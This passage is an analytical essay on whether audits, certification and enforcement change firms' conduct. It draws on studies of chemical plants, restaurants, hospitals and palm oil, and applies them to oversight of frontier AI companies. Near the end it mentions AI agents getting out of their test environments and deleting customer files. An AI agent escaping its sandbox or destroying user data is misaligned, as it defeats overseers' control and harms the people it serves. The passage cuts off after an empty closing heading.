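Penalties can make firms less willing to look. Coglianese and Lazer add a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal a change that helps only the public, costs the firm $2 million, and becomes compulsory once the regulator knows about it. The study is now worth 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or minus $100,000, so the firm would avoid it even if it were free. An AI company might likewise look less hard for dangerous abilities in its models if finding one meant a compulsory delay. This is a serious argument for keeping at least some checks without penalties, but removing penalties does not help when the company finds a danger and the remedy costs more than the company would gain from it. Coglianese and Lazer think firms usually lack sufficient reason both to plan and to carry out the plan, and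 that regulators will therefore usually have to enforce both.

A Massachusetts law comes close to a test of planning without enforcement. It requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace how the chemicals move through their plants, write a plan for using less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it. Firms do not have to carry out the plan, and the state does not publish it, so publicity cannot explain much of what they do afterwards. In one survey, about 80 per cent of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. They might have done some of these anyway, and "at least some" could mean one small project.

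The state credits the law with at least part of a 41 per cent fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999. But many New England states without comparable laws also cut toxic emissions by more than the national average, so the fall in one state is weak evidence that the law worked.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, had a better comparison. Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s and the others did not. According to a summary by the EPA, the US environmental regulator, Bennear followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at those under a planning law with changes at the rest. The comparison covered the amount of toxic chemicals plants released, their efforts to prevent pollution, and the number of toxic chemicals they reported. Plants under a planning law reduced their releases by more and were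 more likely to cut pollution at its source.

This is the best evidence for the optimists' view. The laws covered plants whether or not their managers cared about pollution, so the result does not come from careful firms volunteering. But states that passed planning laws may have differed from the others in ways that also reduced pollution. The plants also reported their own releases, and a plant that starts counting properly may report more pollution while emitting less. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of state pollution-prevention programmes, finds that better monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports.

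The results for food are harder to interpret. In the late 1990s US regulators began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the points in production where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point, and record whether they kept to it. Salmonella in meat then fell by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product. Yet in-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations at 44, mostly because the plants had not fully analysed their hazards. Perhaps even a poor plan makes people more careful, or perhaps something else reduced the contamination, since inspectors were also present in every plant and the government set separate limits for salmonella.

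In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that strategies based on planning can bring improvements, but that these are probably not large or reliable enough to be society's main protection for the environment.

### Grades in restaurant windows

The best-known evidence for publishing inspection results comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by an estimated 20 per cent. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the fall, so restaurants themselves seemed to have become safer.

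Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the hospital finding with more data and concluded that it did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before the grades came in, and illness then fell sharply across Southern California in 1998. When Ho and colleagues ran the same test on neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. They also objected that the original analysis had left out the most common foodborne germ after salmonella, and that a few outbreaks accounted for most of the hospital cases, so chance could easily look like an effect in a short study.

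In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original result. Hospital cases in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of California, but the difference was large only when compared with the centre and north of the state, and was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in nearby counties, for instance because chains applied the same rules everywhere, which would hide the effect.

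That could be true, but the end of a regional outbreak would produce the same pattern and seems the simpler explanation. Grades may still affect health. Ho and colleagues found that even better-designed tests could miss a substantial benefit because the data were too noisy. The dispute does not undermine the findings on scores and customers, but the effect on illness remains unknown. Publishing results can therefore change what customers do and what inspectors record. It can probably also change some of what happens in kitchens, although inspectors might have marked more generously once a grade could affect a restaurant's income.

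The effect could be weaker for AI companies than for restaurants. A diner who sees a poor grade in the window can easily eat elsewhere, but a company that has built its products on one developer's model may need months to switch. Also, most of the people a dangerous model could harm are not the developer's customers.

### Auditing frontier AI companies

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI companies should be audited, and that auditors should examine the whole company instead of only its models. They say an auditor who tests a model in isolation can misjudge the company's risks, because those also depend on its hardware and on how it makes decisions. They add that a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company can use it. The Hugging Face break-in is an example of such early harm.

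The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, such as for a cyber attack; harmful behaviour that nobody intended; theft of models or user data; and wider social effects, such as addiction to AI. For each, they would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would need to see inside the models, study how the company trains them and divides its computing power, read records of management decisions, and interview staff.

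Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels, AAL-1, as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced companies. At AAL-2, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's word, and assess risks across the whole organisation.

An audit of this kind could work in all four ways described above. Someone in the company would have to gather evidence for each safety claim, and interviews would give worried staff a chance to speak to an outsider. Reports with a standard structure would make companies easier to compare. The public would see a summary or an edited version, while the board would receive the full text. Insurers and customers could then act on the findings. Brundage and colleagues also want automated monitoring between periodic reviews, and a fresh review after a new release or a serious incident,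 so that a company could not prepare for one visit a year and relax afterwards.

No such audit has yet been shown to change a frontier company's practice. Brundage and colleagues, who propose the audits, include staff of METR and Apollo Research, organisations that test AI models and might gain work if audits became common. To address the checkbox problem, they propose that funders pay for public assessments of the auditors' work, and that policymakers create an overseer with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. They would also restrict staff moves between auditing firms and AI companies, and stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

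Brundage and colleagues look to insurance, and to government contracts that require an audit, to persuade companies to accept audits. So even these advocates do not expect checking to spread by itself. Developers that now give outsiders private access usually do so under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence when the outsiders test, what they examine and whether they publish.

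## The view that checking works only with power behind it

Other researchers think the effect of a check depends on who receives the result. They argue that an inspector's report changes what a company does when someone who can penalize the company, such as a regulator, judge, insurer or large customer, acts on it. An equally careful inspection would change little if nobody acted on the report.

The checking body doesn't need to hold this power itself. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, cannot fine a country, but it publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks then become warier of doing business there. Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator, says that if compliance is voluntary, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". TechCentral reports his view that the task force and the Basel committee, which sets rules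 for banks, both worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

### When complying is cheaper

The simplest version of the argument assumes that a company counts only money. Such a company complies with a requirement when

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that an inspector finds a breach, r is the chance that the inspector then reports it to someone who can act, L is the loss that follows, and c is the cost of complying.

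Suppose a testing programme would cost an AI company $50 million. If the company skips it, an inspector has an even chance of noticing, and inspectors report four in ten of the breaches they find. Then p × r is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so the company expects to pay for only one breach in five. The loss has to exceed $50 million ÷ 0.2, or $250 million, before complying is cheaper. The figure rises quickly as reporting becomes less likely:

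| Chance that the inspector reports a breach (r) | Loss needed to make complying cheaper |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | more than $250 million |
| 0.2 | more than $500 million |
| 0.1 | more than $1 billion |
| 0.02 | more than $5 billion |

If there is no chance that an inspector will report a violation, no penalty is large enough to deter it. A company can lower that chance without deceiving anyone, for example by signing a contract that keeps the findings confidential or by choosing an inspector who hopes to be hired again.

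The law proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would raise all three terms on the left of the formula. Breaches would be easier to find because outside evaluators would see the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and staff could raise concerns anonymously. Evaluators would be largely free to publish their criticisms. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Fines would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

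Anthropic doesn't suggest a percentage. At 1 per cent, a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the proposal's threshold, would pay $5 million, and one with $50 billion would pay $500 million. If the testing programme cost each company $50 million, only the larger one would save money by complying.

Real companies also act for reasons the formula leaves out. Engineers may run a safety test because they think it is right, and managers may follow a rule without working out what a breach would cost. Companies break some rules by mistake.

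Rivals matter too, because they affect the cost of complying. Suppose $40 million of the $50 million is business that the company would lose to a competitor that skips the tests. If the competitor has to run them as well, the cost falls to $10 million, and a loss of just over $50 million is enough to make complying worthwhile. A rule that binds everyone can therefore work with a much smaller penalty. This is one reason a company might ask for regulation that it would not follow alone.

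Raising L can also lower r. If the only available penalty would ruin a company, an inspector may hesitate to report a breach, and an official may hesitate to act on the report.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving regulators a range of penalties they would be willing to use, arranged as a pyramid. The regulator deals with most companies at the base, through persuasion. A company that does not respond gets a warning letter, then a civil fine, then a criminal prosecution. Near the top, the regulator suspends the company's licence, and at the peak it revokes the licence. The regulator moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when it starts to comply.

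Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to begin with persuasion because it is cheap, and because punishing people who meant to comply makes them resentful and encourages them to look for loopholes. But they think persuasion works best when both sides know that penalties could follow. A regulator whose only penalty is to close a company will almost never use it, and the company knows this. Having several smaller penalties lets the regulator make a believable threat at each step.

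They apply the same idea to whole systems of rules. The government first lets an industry regulate itself. If companies abuse this freedom, it can move to enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and the law punishes violations. The next level is ordinary regulation, where the state writes the rules. An industry that expects the government to move up a level has a reason to regulate itself well. The White House Accord resembles enforced self-regulation, but it lacks a regulator's approval and legal penalties, so it is still self-regulation, the lowest level.

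The threat of federal law is not very credible now. Sriram Krishnan, the former White House adviser whom SAFA's founders have approached to run it, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

California poses a more serious threat. On 18 November its governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would also let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet law, but they give SAFA's founders a reason to show that their own standards are strict.

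Ayres and Braithwaite recognised a weakness in the pyramid. Officials who spend years in friendly talks with a company may come to share its views. They propose bringing in a public interest group that sees the same information as the regulator, takes part in negotiations, and can go to court if the regulator fails to act. A seat on an AI safety council could give a civil society group the information and the place in negotiations, but the right to sue would have to come from law.

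Gradual escalation also suits some breaches better than others. If a company files an incident report late, a regulator can telephone and see whether the next one arrives on time. If a company is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, there may be no chance to correct the first mistake. The regulator might then need the power to skip the milder steps and stop the release.

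### Voluntary programmes as clubs

Companies can also impose costs on one another. Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski's *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006) describes voluntary programmes as clubs. A swimming club charges a fee for a pool that non-members cannot use. Members of a voluntary environmental programme do more than the law requires, and in return they gain a good name with customers, regulators and neighbours.

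Such a club has to attract members. A stricter standard makes this harder but also makes the club's name worth more. The club also has to stop members from using the name without doing the work. Prakash and Potoski call the means of doing this "swords". A strong sword combines outside audits, publication of the results and punishment for members that fail. A medium sword has audits and publication, and a weak one has only audits. In the formula, audits raise p, publication raises r and sanctions raise L. A club that only audits may find many breaches that have no consequences for its members.

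SAFA would have a weak sword, because its published plans provide for auditors but not for public disclosure or sanctions. Its founders also have less reputation to gain from joining than most club members do. A small manufacturer can gain a reputation from an ISO 14001 certificate that it could not have built alone. Google is already far better known than any standards body it might join, so expelling it would probably hurt SAFA more than Google.

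Antitrust law further limits private sanctions, because competitors who agree to shut another company out of a market may be breaking that law. In September, Amodei asked for permission under antitrust law for rivals to coordinate a slower pace of development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, though he did not name Anthropic (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*).

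A self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA gets much of its strength from the state. Mark Thomas wrote in Lawfare that the existing Frontier Model Forum, by comparison, lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body*, 2026). SAFA, as planned, would also lack all three.

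### Who should hold the power

By July, Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release. They disagreed about whether the government should have the final word, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would give the power to its FINRA-style body. During the voluntary phase, a company that stayed away would lose little except the prestige Hassabis expects the "Frontier Lab" label to carry. Once passing became compulsory, failure could cost a large developer far more than the $250 million in the example. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to be made compulsory. Companies would help design the early tests, but he wants the body eventually to write its own and keep them secret, so that developers cannot tune their models to pass.

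The body would also need a legal basis for its authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations (Fortune, 2026). Fortune cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering an AI body under the commission. That would put a financial markets regulator in charge of the people testing AI models, but giving the job to another agency would probably take an act of Congress.

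In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would give the power to block releases to the government itself, on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Companies would have to submit their largest models for outside testing in four areas: cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. He leaves open whether a government agency or government-authorised private organisations should run the tests. He and Hassabis are therefore closer on who should test than comparing the FAA with FINRA suggests. They differ mainly over who should be able to stop a company that fails the tests, and how soon.

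Anthropic's framework, published with the essay, is more cautious about this power. It offers several options and says governments could start with a lighter version. Under one option, an agency could fine a company, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for each of these. They could also let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own view of the danger. This would protect companies from a hostile official, but the agency would depend heavily on the evaluators. If they missed a danger or played it down, the agency might have no grounds to act.

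OpenAI's position is less clear. Altman has called for an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies and use access to advanced models and markets as leverage. But under OpenAI's policy proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

Zuckerberg thinks the greater danger is giving any single institution so much power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, and that AI will be safer if everyone has it. A person with the only superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but Zuckerberg expects that if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses. He has also warned that delaying American models by even a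 month could help foreign competitors, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

In September he added that each company already had enough reason to act alone, because customers want systems they can trust and companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking anyone else to do the same (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

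It is unclear how hard Zuckerberg fought the federal plan. A senior White House official said that he had opposed a FINRA-style body in a call with Trump. Another person told Politico that Zuckerberg had not asked Trump to change his position, and had asked only that the body's appointees share the president's light-touch approach. TNW relayed both anonymous accounts but could not verify the call.

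The export controls that forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June support part of Zuckerberg's argument. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned afterwards that officials could use such controls against any company that became "inconvenient". Anthropic's suggestion that an agency should have to go to court addresses the same fear.

Liability is a weaker substitute for a power to block releases. It can be expensive. Chris Thomas reports that Meta, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle US state lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. But courts usually award damages after the harm, and someone must first trace it to a particular company. A hospital that suffers a cyber attack may never learn which model helped the attacker, so p and r could both be very small. A company also cannot pay for a disaster that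 costs more than everything it owns.

Zuckerberg's case for spreading power is also compatible with some outside checks on AI companies. He proposes that developers let the government review models partway through training. He says Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. A board can stop a launch, which gives it more power than most auditors have. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

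## Whether members improve or careful companies join

All three views lead to predictions about companies that submit to outside checks. One obvious test, comparing companies that have joined a standards body with companies that have not, can give badly misleading results.

Suppose an industry has 100 companies. Fifty are careful and have 2 accidents each per year, and fifty are careless and have 6 each. A new standards body opens. All the careful companies join, because they already meet its standard, and none of the careless ones do. The body can truthfully advertise that its members have a third as many accidents as other companies. But it has prevented no accidents, because the industry had 400 a year before the body opened and still has 400.

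Researchers call this a selection effect, meaning a difference between members and non-members that existed before anyone joined. If careless companies join to improve their image, the effect can also make members look worse than non-members, even when membership has helped them.

### Removing part of the error

Following the same companies before and after they join helps, because a company that was always careful will look careful in both periods. But other things change over time too. If better sensors cut accidents by a quarter across the industry in the years after the body opened, each member would go from 2 accidents a year to 1.5, and people might mistake that drop for an effect of joining.

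To correct for this, researchers look for non-members that resembled the members at the start. Suppose ten of the fifty careful companies never joined. The sensors would cut their accidents from 2 to 1.5 as well. The estimate is then

effect of membership = change among members − change among matched non-members

which gives −0.5 − (−0.5), or zero, the right answer. The matching matters. Accidents at the careless companies fell from 6 to 4.5, a drop of 1.5 each, so a researcher who used them for comparison might conclude that membership had slowed the members down.

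This method removes differences that stay the same over time and trends that affect both groups equally, but not the effects of other changes that happen when a company joins. For example, an ambitious new safety director may both persuade a company to join and reduce its accidents. The method also misses some of the benefit if non-members copy what members do, because both groups then improve.

### Responsible Care

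The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's main trade association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme had six codes with over 100 management practices, but it set no pollution levels for companies to meet. Companies had to keep reducing their waste but could choose how much and by what means, so even using less office paper might count. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the assessment.

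King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic emissions each facility reported to the EPA by how poisonous each chemical was, then compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of that size in the same line of business. The firms in the programme tended to be larger and better known than the others. They also tended to be dirtier than similar firms, which is the reverse of the example above. King and Lenox suggest that dirty firms had more to gain from membership because they could learn from cleaner ones and, after an accident, could point to the programme as proof that they had followed accepted practice.

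King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than non-members. In one analysis, members improved more slowly. In another, which compared each firm only with itself, the difference was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. That second analysis had little data to draw on, because it depended on firms that joined or left after 1990, and membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. A report that looked only at members before and after they joined could have made membership seem very effective, because the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

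The programme may have done better than these results suggest, for two reasons. First, members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. Second, the programme may have put pressure on firms outside it. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms that stayed out.

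*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tried to deal with selection more directly. It used what economists call instruments, which are outside pressures that would make a firm more likely to join but would not themselves change pollution at the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then be in the programme too, although nothing had changed there. If membership makes plants cleaner, the Louisiana plant should become cleaner.

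They applied this method to data from 1988 to 2001 on 2,735 plants. In an ordinary comparison, adjusted for factors such as plant size and industry, members' plants emitted roughly 20 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee than other plants. With the instruments, the difference shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from which firms joined. The main estimate was consistent with anything from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase, so even at the favourable end of that range, the programme reduced pollution only slightly.

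The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and had a worse result for the programme. Members' plants polluted 15.9 per cent more than equivalent plants outside it. The large difference between the versions suggests that the estimated size of any harm depends on details of the analysis. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

The method assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not spread to the firm's other plants, which is questionable for companies that run many similar plants. But if the New Jersey plant's improvements did spread to Louisiana, this would probably have made membership look more effective than it was, and the programme still showed no benefit.

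The results for accidents are more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved their accident records. Their instrument was regulatory pressure over pollution, which might push a firm to join but should not directly affect how often its plants have accidents.

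One possible explanation is that a company bears more of the harm from its accidents than from its pollution. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A manager who learns at an industry meeting how to prevent explosions has good reason to use the advice even if nobody checks. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's argument that a planning requirement is enough by itself when the company would gain from carrying out the plan.

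### Adding outside auditors

The lack of outside checking seemed an obvious weakness in Responsible Care, and King and Lenox hoped third-party verification would finally let the programme achieve its promise. The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification compulsory from 2005 and still requires third-party audits.

Researchers could test the effect of the change because it applied to members and not to other chemical companies. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant average effect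 on accidents. These results do not prove that certification did nothing. Serious accidents are rare, so a study can easily miss a modest fall in their number.

The auditors may have had too little to enforce. In 1988, 87 per cent of the programme went beyond what the law required, according to Quality Digest, but by 2002 only 25 per cent did, because the law had come to require more of it. By then the standard had little depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far an agreement makes its members do more than they would have done without it.

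These results weaken the case that outside auditors would make voluntary schemes effective, though auditors might achieve more with a stricter standard or where failing an audit has serious consequences.

### Certified factories

ISO 14001, the international standard for managing environmental effects, has a better record. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than others did, even after the researchers tried to control for other differences. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, which covered about 3,700 facilities, they found that certification also improved compliance with government regulations. Other studies of ISO 14001 have had mixed results.

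It is not obvious why ISO 14001 would succeed where Responsible Care failed, since both let companies choose their own targets. Outside audits are one difference, although adding them to Responsible Care did not noticeably help. Companies also join the two programs for different reasons. A chemical company that wanted its trade association's lobbying and publicity had to accept Responsible Care, whether or not it cared about the codes. A factory that pays for an ISO 14001 certificate gets little besides the certificate and the work that goes with it.

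This could mean that ISO 14001 changes factories because their managers take it seriously, or that the managers who apply had already decided to cut pollution. Controlling for a factory's past emissions would not rule out the second possibility, because a new decision to improve does not show up in the past record. The positive results for ISO 14001 are therefore less secure than the large number of facilities might suggest.

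OHSAS 18001, a widely used workplace safety standard since replaced by ISO 45001, required employers to have certain processes and procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined whether certified workplaces were safer. An earlier version, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, describes how they combined confidential records from some of the world's largest certifiers with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This method is considerably better than asking companies whether certification had helped them.

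The study seems to have found both that safer organisations join and that members improve. Bureau Veritas, a certification company, reports that certification attracted organisations that were already safer. BSI's *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance?* reports a 20 per cent improvement among companies that adopted the standard. BSI also sells certification, so it has an interest in publicising the second finding. Both findings can be true. If safer workplaces are more likely to seek certification and then become safer still, a simple comparison with uncertified workplaces will overstate how much certification helped.

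### Certified palm oil

Researchers who study chemical emissions mostly have to rely on companies' own reports, but satellites can photograph forests. Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, used satellite images to check plantations certified by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil. The Roundtable's rules forbid clearing primary forest after 2005 and using fire to clear land.

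Selection was a serious problem here. Carlson and colleagues found that certified plantations were mostly older ones with little forest left. A plantation that cleared its forest years ago gives up almost nothing by promising not to clear any more. Counting only the hectares cleared would make such plantations appear to be protecting forest when they had little left to clear.

Carlson and colleagues therefore compared certified plantations with similar uncertified ones. According to UC Santa Barbara, they estimated that certification reduced deforestation by about 30 per cent between 2000 and 2015. It had no detectable effect on fires or on the clearing of peat swamp forest, which stores a lot of carbon.

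The 30 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. A table in *Correction to Supporting Information* gives estimates from six versions of the analysis. All six show less deforestation on certified plantations, but the largest effect is almost three times the smallest, and three of the six are not statistically significant. Certification probably did slow deforestation, but it is hard to say by how much.

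The standard prohibited using fire, but certification made no visible difference to fires. Some may have spread from neighbouring land, and plantation managers have less control over those than over their own crews clearing forest with bulldozers. Certification could still save only a small part of the forest that palm oil threatened, because few certified plantations had much forest to protect. Carlson and colleagues conclude that more growers would have to join for certification to have a large effect on total forest loss.

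### Hospitals and inspection weeks

Lam, Figueroa, Feyman and colleagues (2018) compared 3,337 accredited American hospitals with 1,063 that had only a state inspection, using records of more than 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over. Among patients admitted for medical conditions, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at the others, Healthcare Dive reports. Among surgical patients, the figure was 2.4 per cent at both. Fewer medical patients were readmitted at accredited hospitals, 22.4 per cent against 23.2 per cent, but patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-inspected ones, according to Crist. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other organisations.

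Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, pointed out that large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to seek Joint Commission accreditation, and that people expect such hospitals to have better results anyway. This selection should have made accreditation look good, but accredited hospitals did only slightly better. Jha said the small difference "really makes you worry" (Advisory Board, 2018).

However, the study cannot show that inspection is useless, because private accreditors inspected one group and state inspectors the other. If both kinds of inspection prevented the same number of deaths, the study would find no difference between the groups.

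Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, made a different objection, that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. He also cited a count of 170 studies of accreditation and certification, of which 135 were favourable and only 4 negative. The first point is reasonable, although patients might expect accreditation to affect survival. The count is weaker evidence, because the studies could all share the same mistake if most of them compared accredited hospitals with others without accounting for selection.

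Studies from other countries show how much the results depend on study design. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* compared the same South Korean hospitals before and after accreditation and found that fewer heart attack and stroke patients died afterwards, but treatment may have been improving for other reasons. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used a comparison group and found no significant improvement overall, and possibly more deaths. *Hospitals accreditation status in Indonesia* found slightly higher death rates in accredited hospitals. It offers as a reason that most referral hospitals are accredited and they receive the sickest patients.

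The second American test avoids most of these problems. Joint Commission inspectors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stay for a week, according to AcademyHealth. Using data from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03 per cent of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the others. This difference cannot be explained by careful hospitals choosing to join, because the study compared each hospital with itself and the hospitals did not choose the week of inspection.

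The difference is small but amounts to 18 fewer deaths for every 10,000 patients. It did not seem to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital. Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, reports that the researchers suggested doctors and nurses were more vigilant because people were watching them.

If the benefit lasts only as long as the inspection, it barely changes a hospital's average death rate. An inspection lasts one week in every 78 to 156, so 18 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients during that week averages out to only one or two fewer per 100,000 over the whole cycle. Lam and colleagues could not have detected an effect that small, even if they had compared inspected hospitals with uninspected ones.

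An effect confined to inspection weeks would also mean that hospitals could already give somewhat safer care without new equipment or a better manual, but had trouble keeping up the effort. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, the Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week as an inspection week. That is good advice, but it leaves hospitals to supply the pressure that inspectors had provided. More frequent visits might help more than a longer list of requirements.

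### When membership changes conduct

The studies suggest that membership can change what companies do, but often by less than a simple comparison of members and non-members implies. The evidence of improvement is most convincing where companies themselves stood to gain. Membership seems to have helped reduce explosions and worker injuries, both of which cost companies money. The clearest failure is pollution from chemical plants, where companies would have paid for improvements that mostly benefited other people.

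ISO 14001 and palm oil certification do not fit this pattern neatly, since cutting emissions and sparing forests also benefit outsiders. Both programmes used outside auditors, and customers could ask for the certificate. But outside auditors made no measurable difference to Responsible Care, so auditing alone probably does not explain the better results. Demand from buyers for a certificate may give companies a reason to change that they lack when they can earn only a trade association's logo.

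This suggests that joining a voluntary body is less likely to change how an AI company handles risks that fall mostly on other people, unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer also acts on the results. A company loses money if somebody steals its model or if its agents delete a customer's files, so it might adopt good advice about either without much pressure. But it would suffer only a small part of the harm if its model helped somebody start an epidemic.

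### Why the same studies would not work for AI

The studies of Responsible Care could compare members with non-members because the chemical industry had over a thousand firms, most of them outside the programme. The same comparison would be harder in frontier AI, which has only a handful of companies.

Suppose that three of six AI companies join a standards body and that membership makes no difference. The three members would still be the three most improved companies one time in twenty by luck. No ranking of six companies could give stronger evidence, and this only just reaches the threshold researchers usually require. With three members and one outsider, the members would take the top three places by luck one time in four.

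There may also be no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all firms usually adopt a self-regulatory programme at the same time, which makes its effects difficult to identify. If a few companies did stay out, they would be poor matches for the members. Meta differs from Anthropic in size, products and views on open models, and any of these could explain a difference in safety.

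The effect of membership would also be hard to measure. King and Lenox had ten years of public emissions reports from one of America's most closely measured industries, and they thought a similar study would be "almost impossible" in many others. AI companies publish no comparable data on how often they skip tests or how often agents get out of their test environments. Comparing a company's practices before and after it joined would also be unreliable, because models change so much from year to year. The deadlines under the Accord fall within weeks of SAFA's planned launch, so researchers could not easily tell which had caused a change.

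The hospital inspections suggest a more practical design. Barnett and colleagues compared the same hospitals with and without inspectors present, so they did not need any non-members. An AI company runs many safety tests a year. If inspectors chose at random which ones to observe, and the company kept the same records for all of them, researchers could see whether engineers worked differently when observed. This would not show whether the company would have been safer outside the standards body, and researchers would need access to the company's internal logs.

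## Whether inspectors find and report what is wrong

An inspector can miss a fault, or see it and leave it out of the report. Researchers who studied membership mostly could not tell how often inspectors did either, because nobody had measured the same plants independently. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists took independent measurements and tested a different way of choosing and paying the inspectors.

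### Pollution audits in Gujarat

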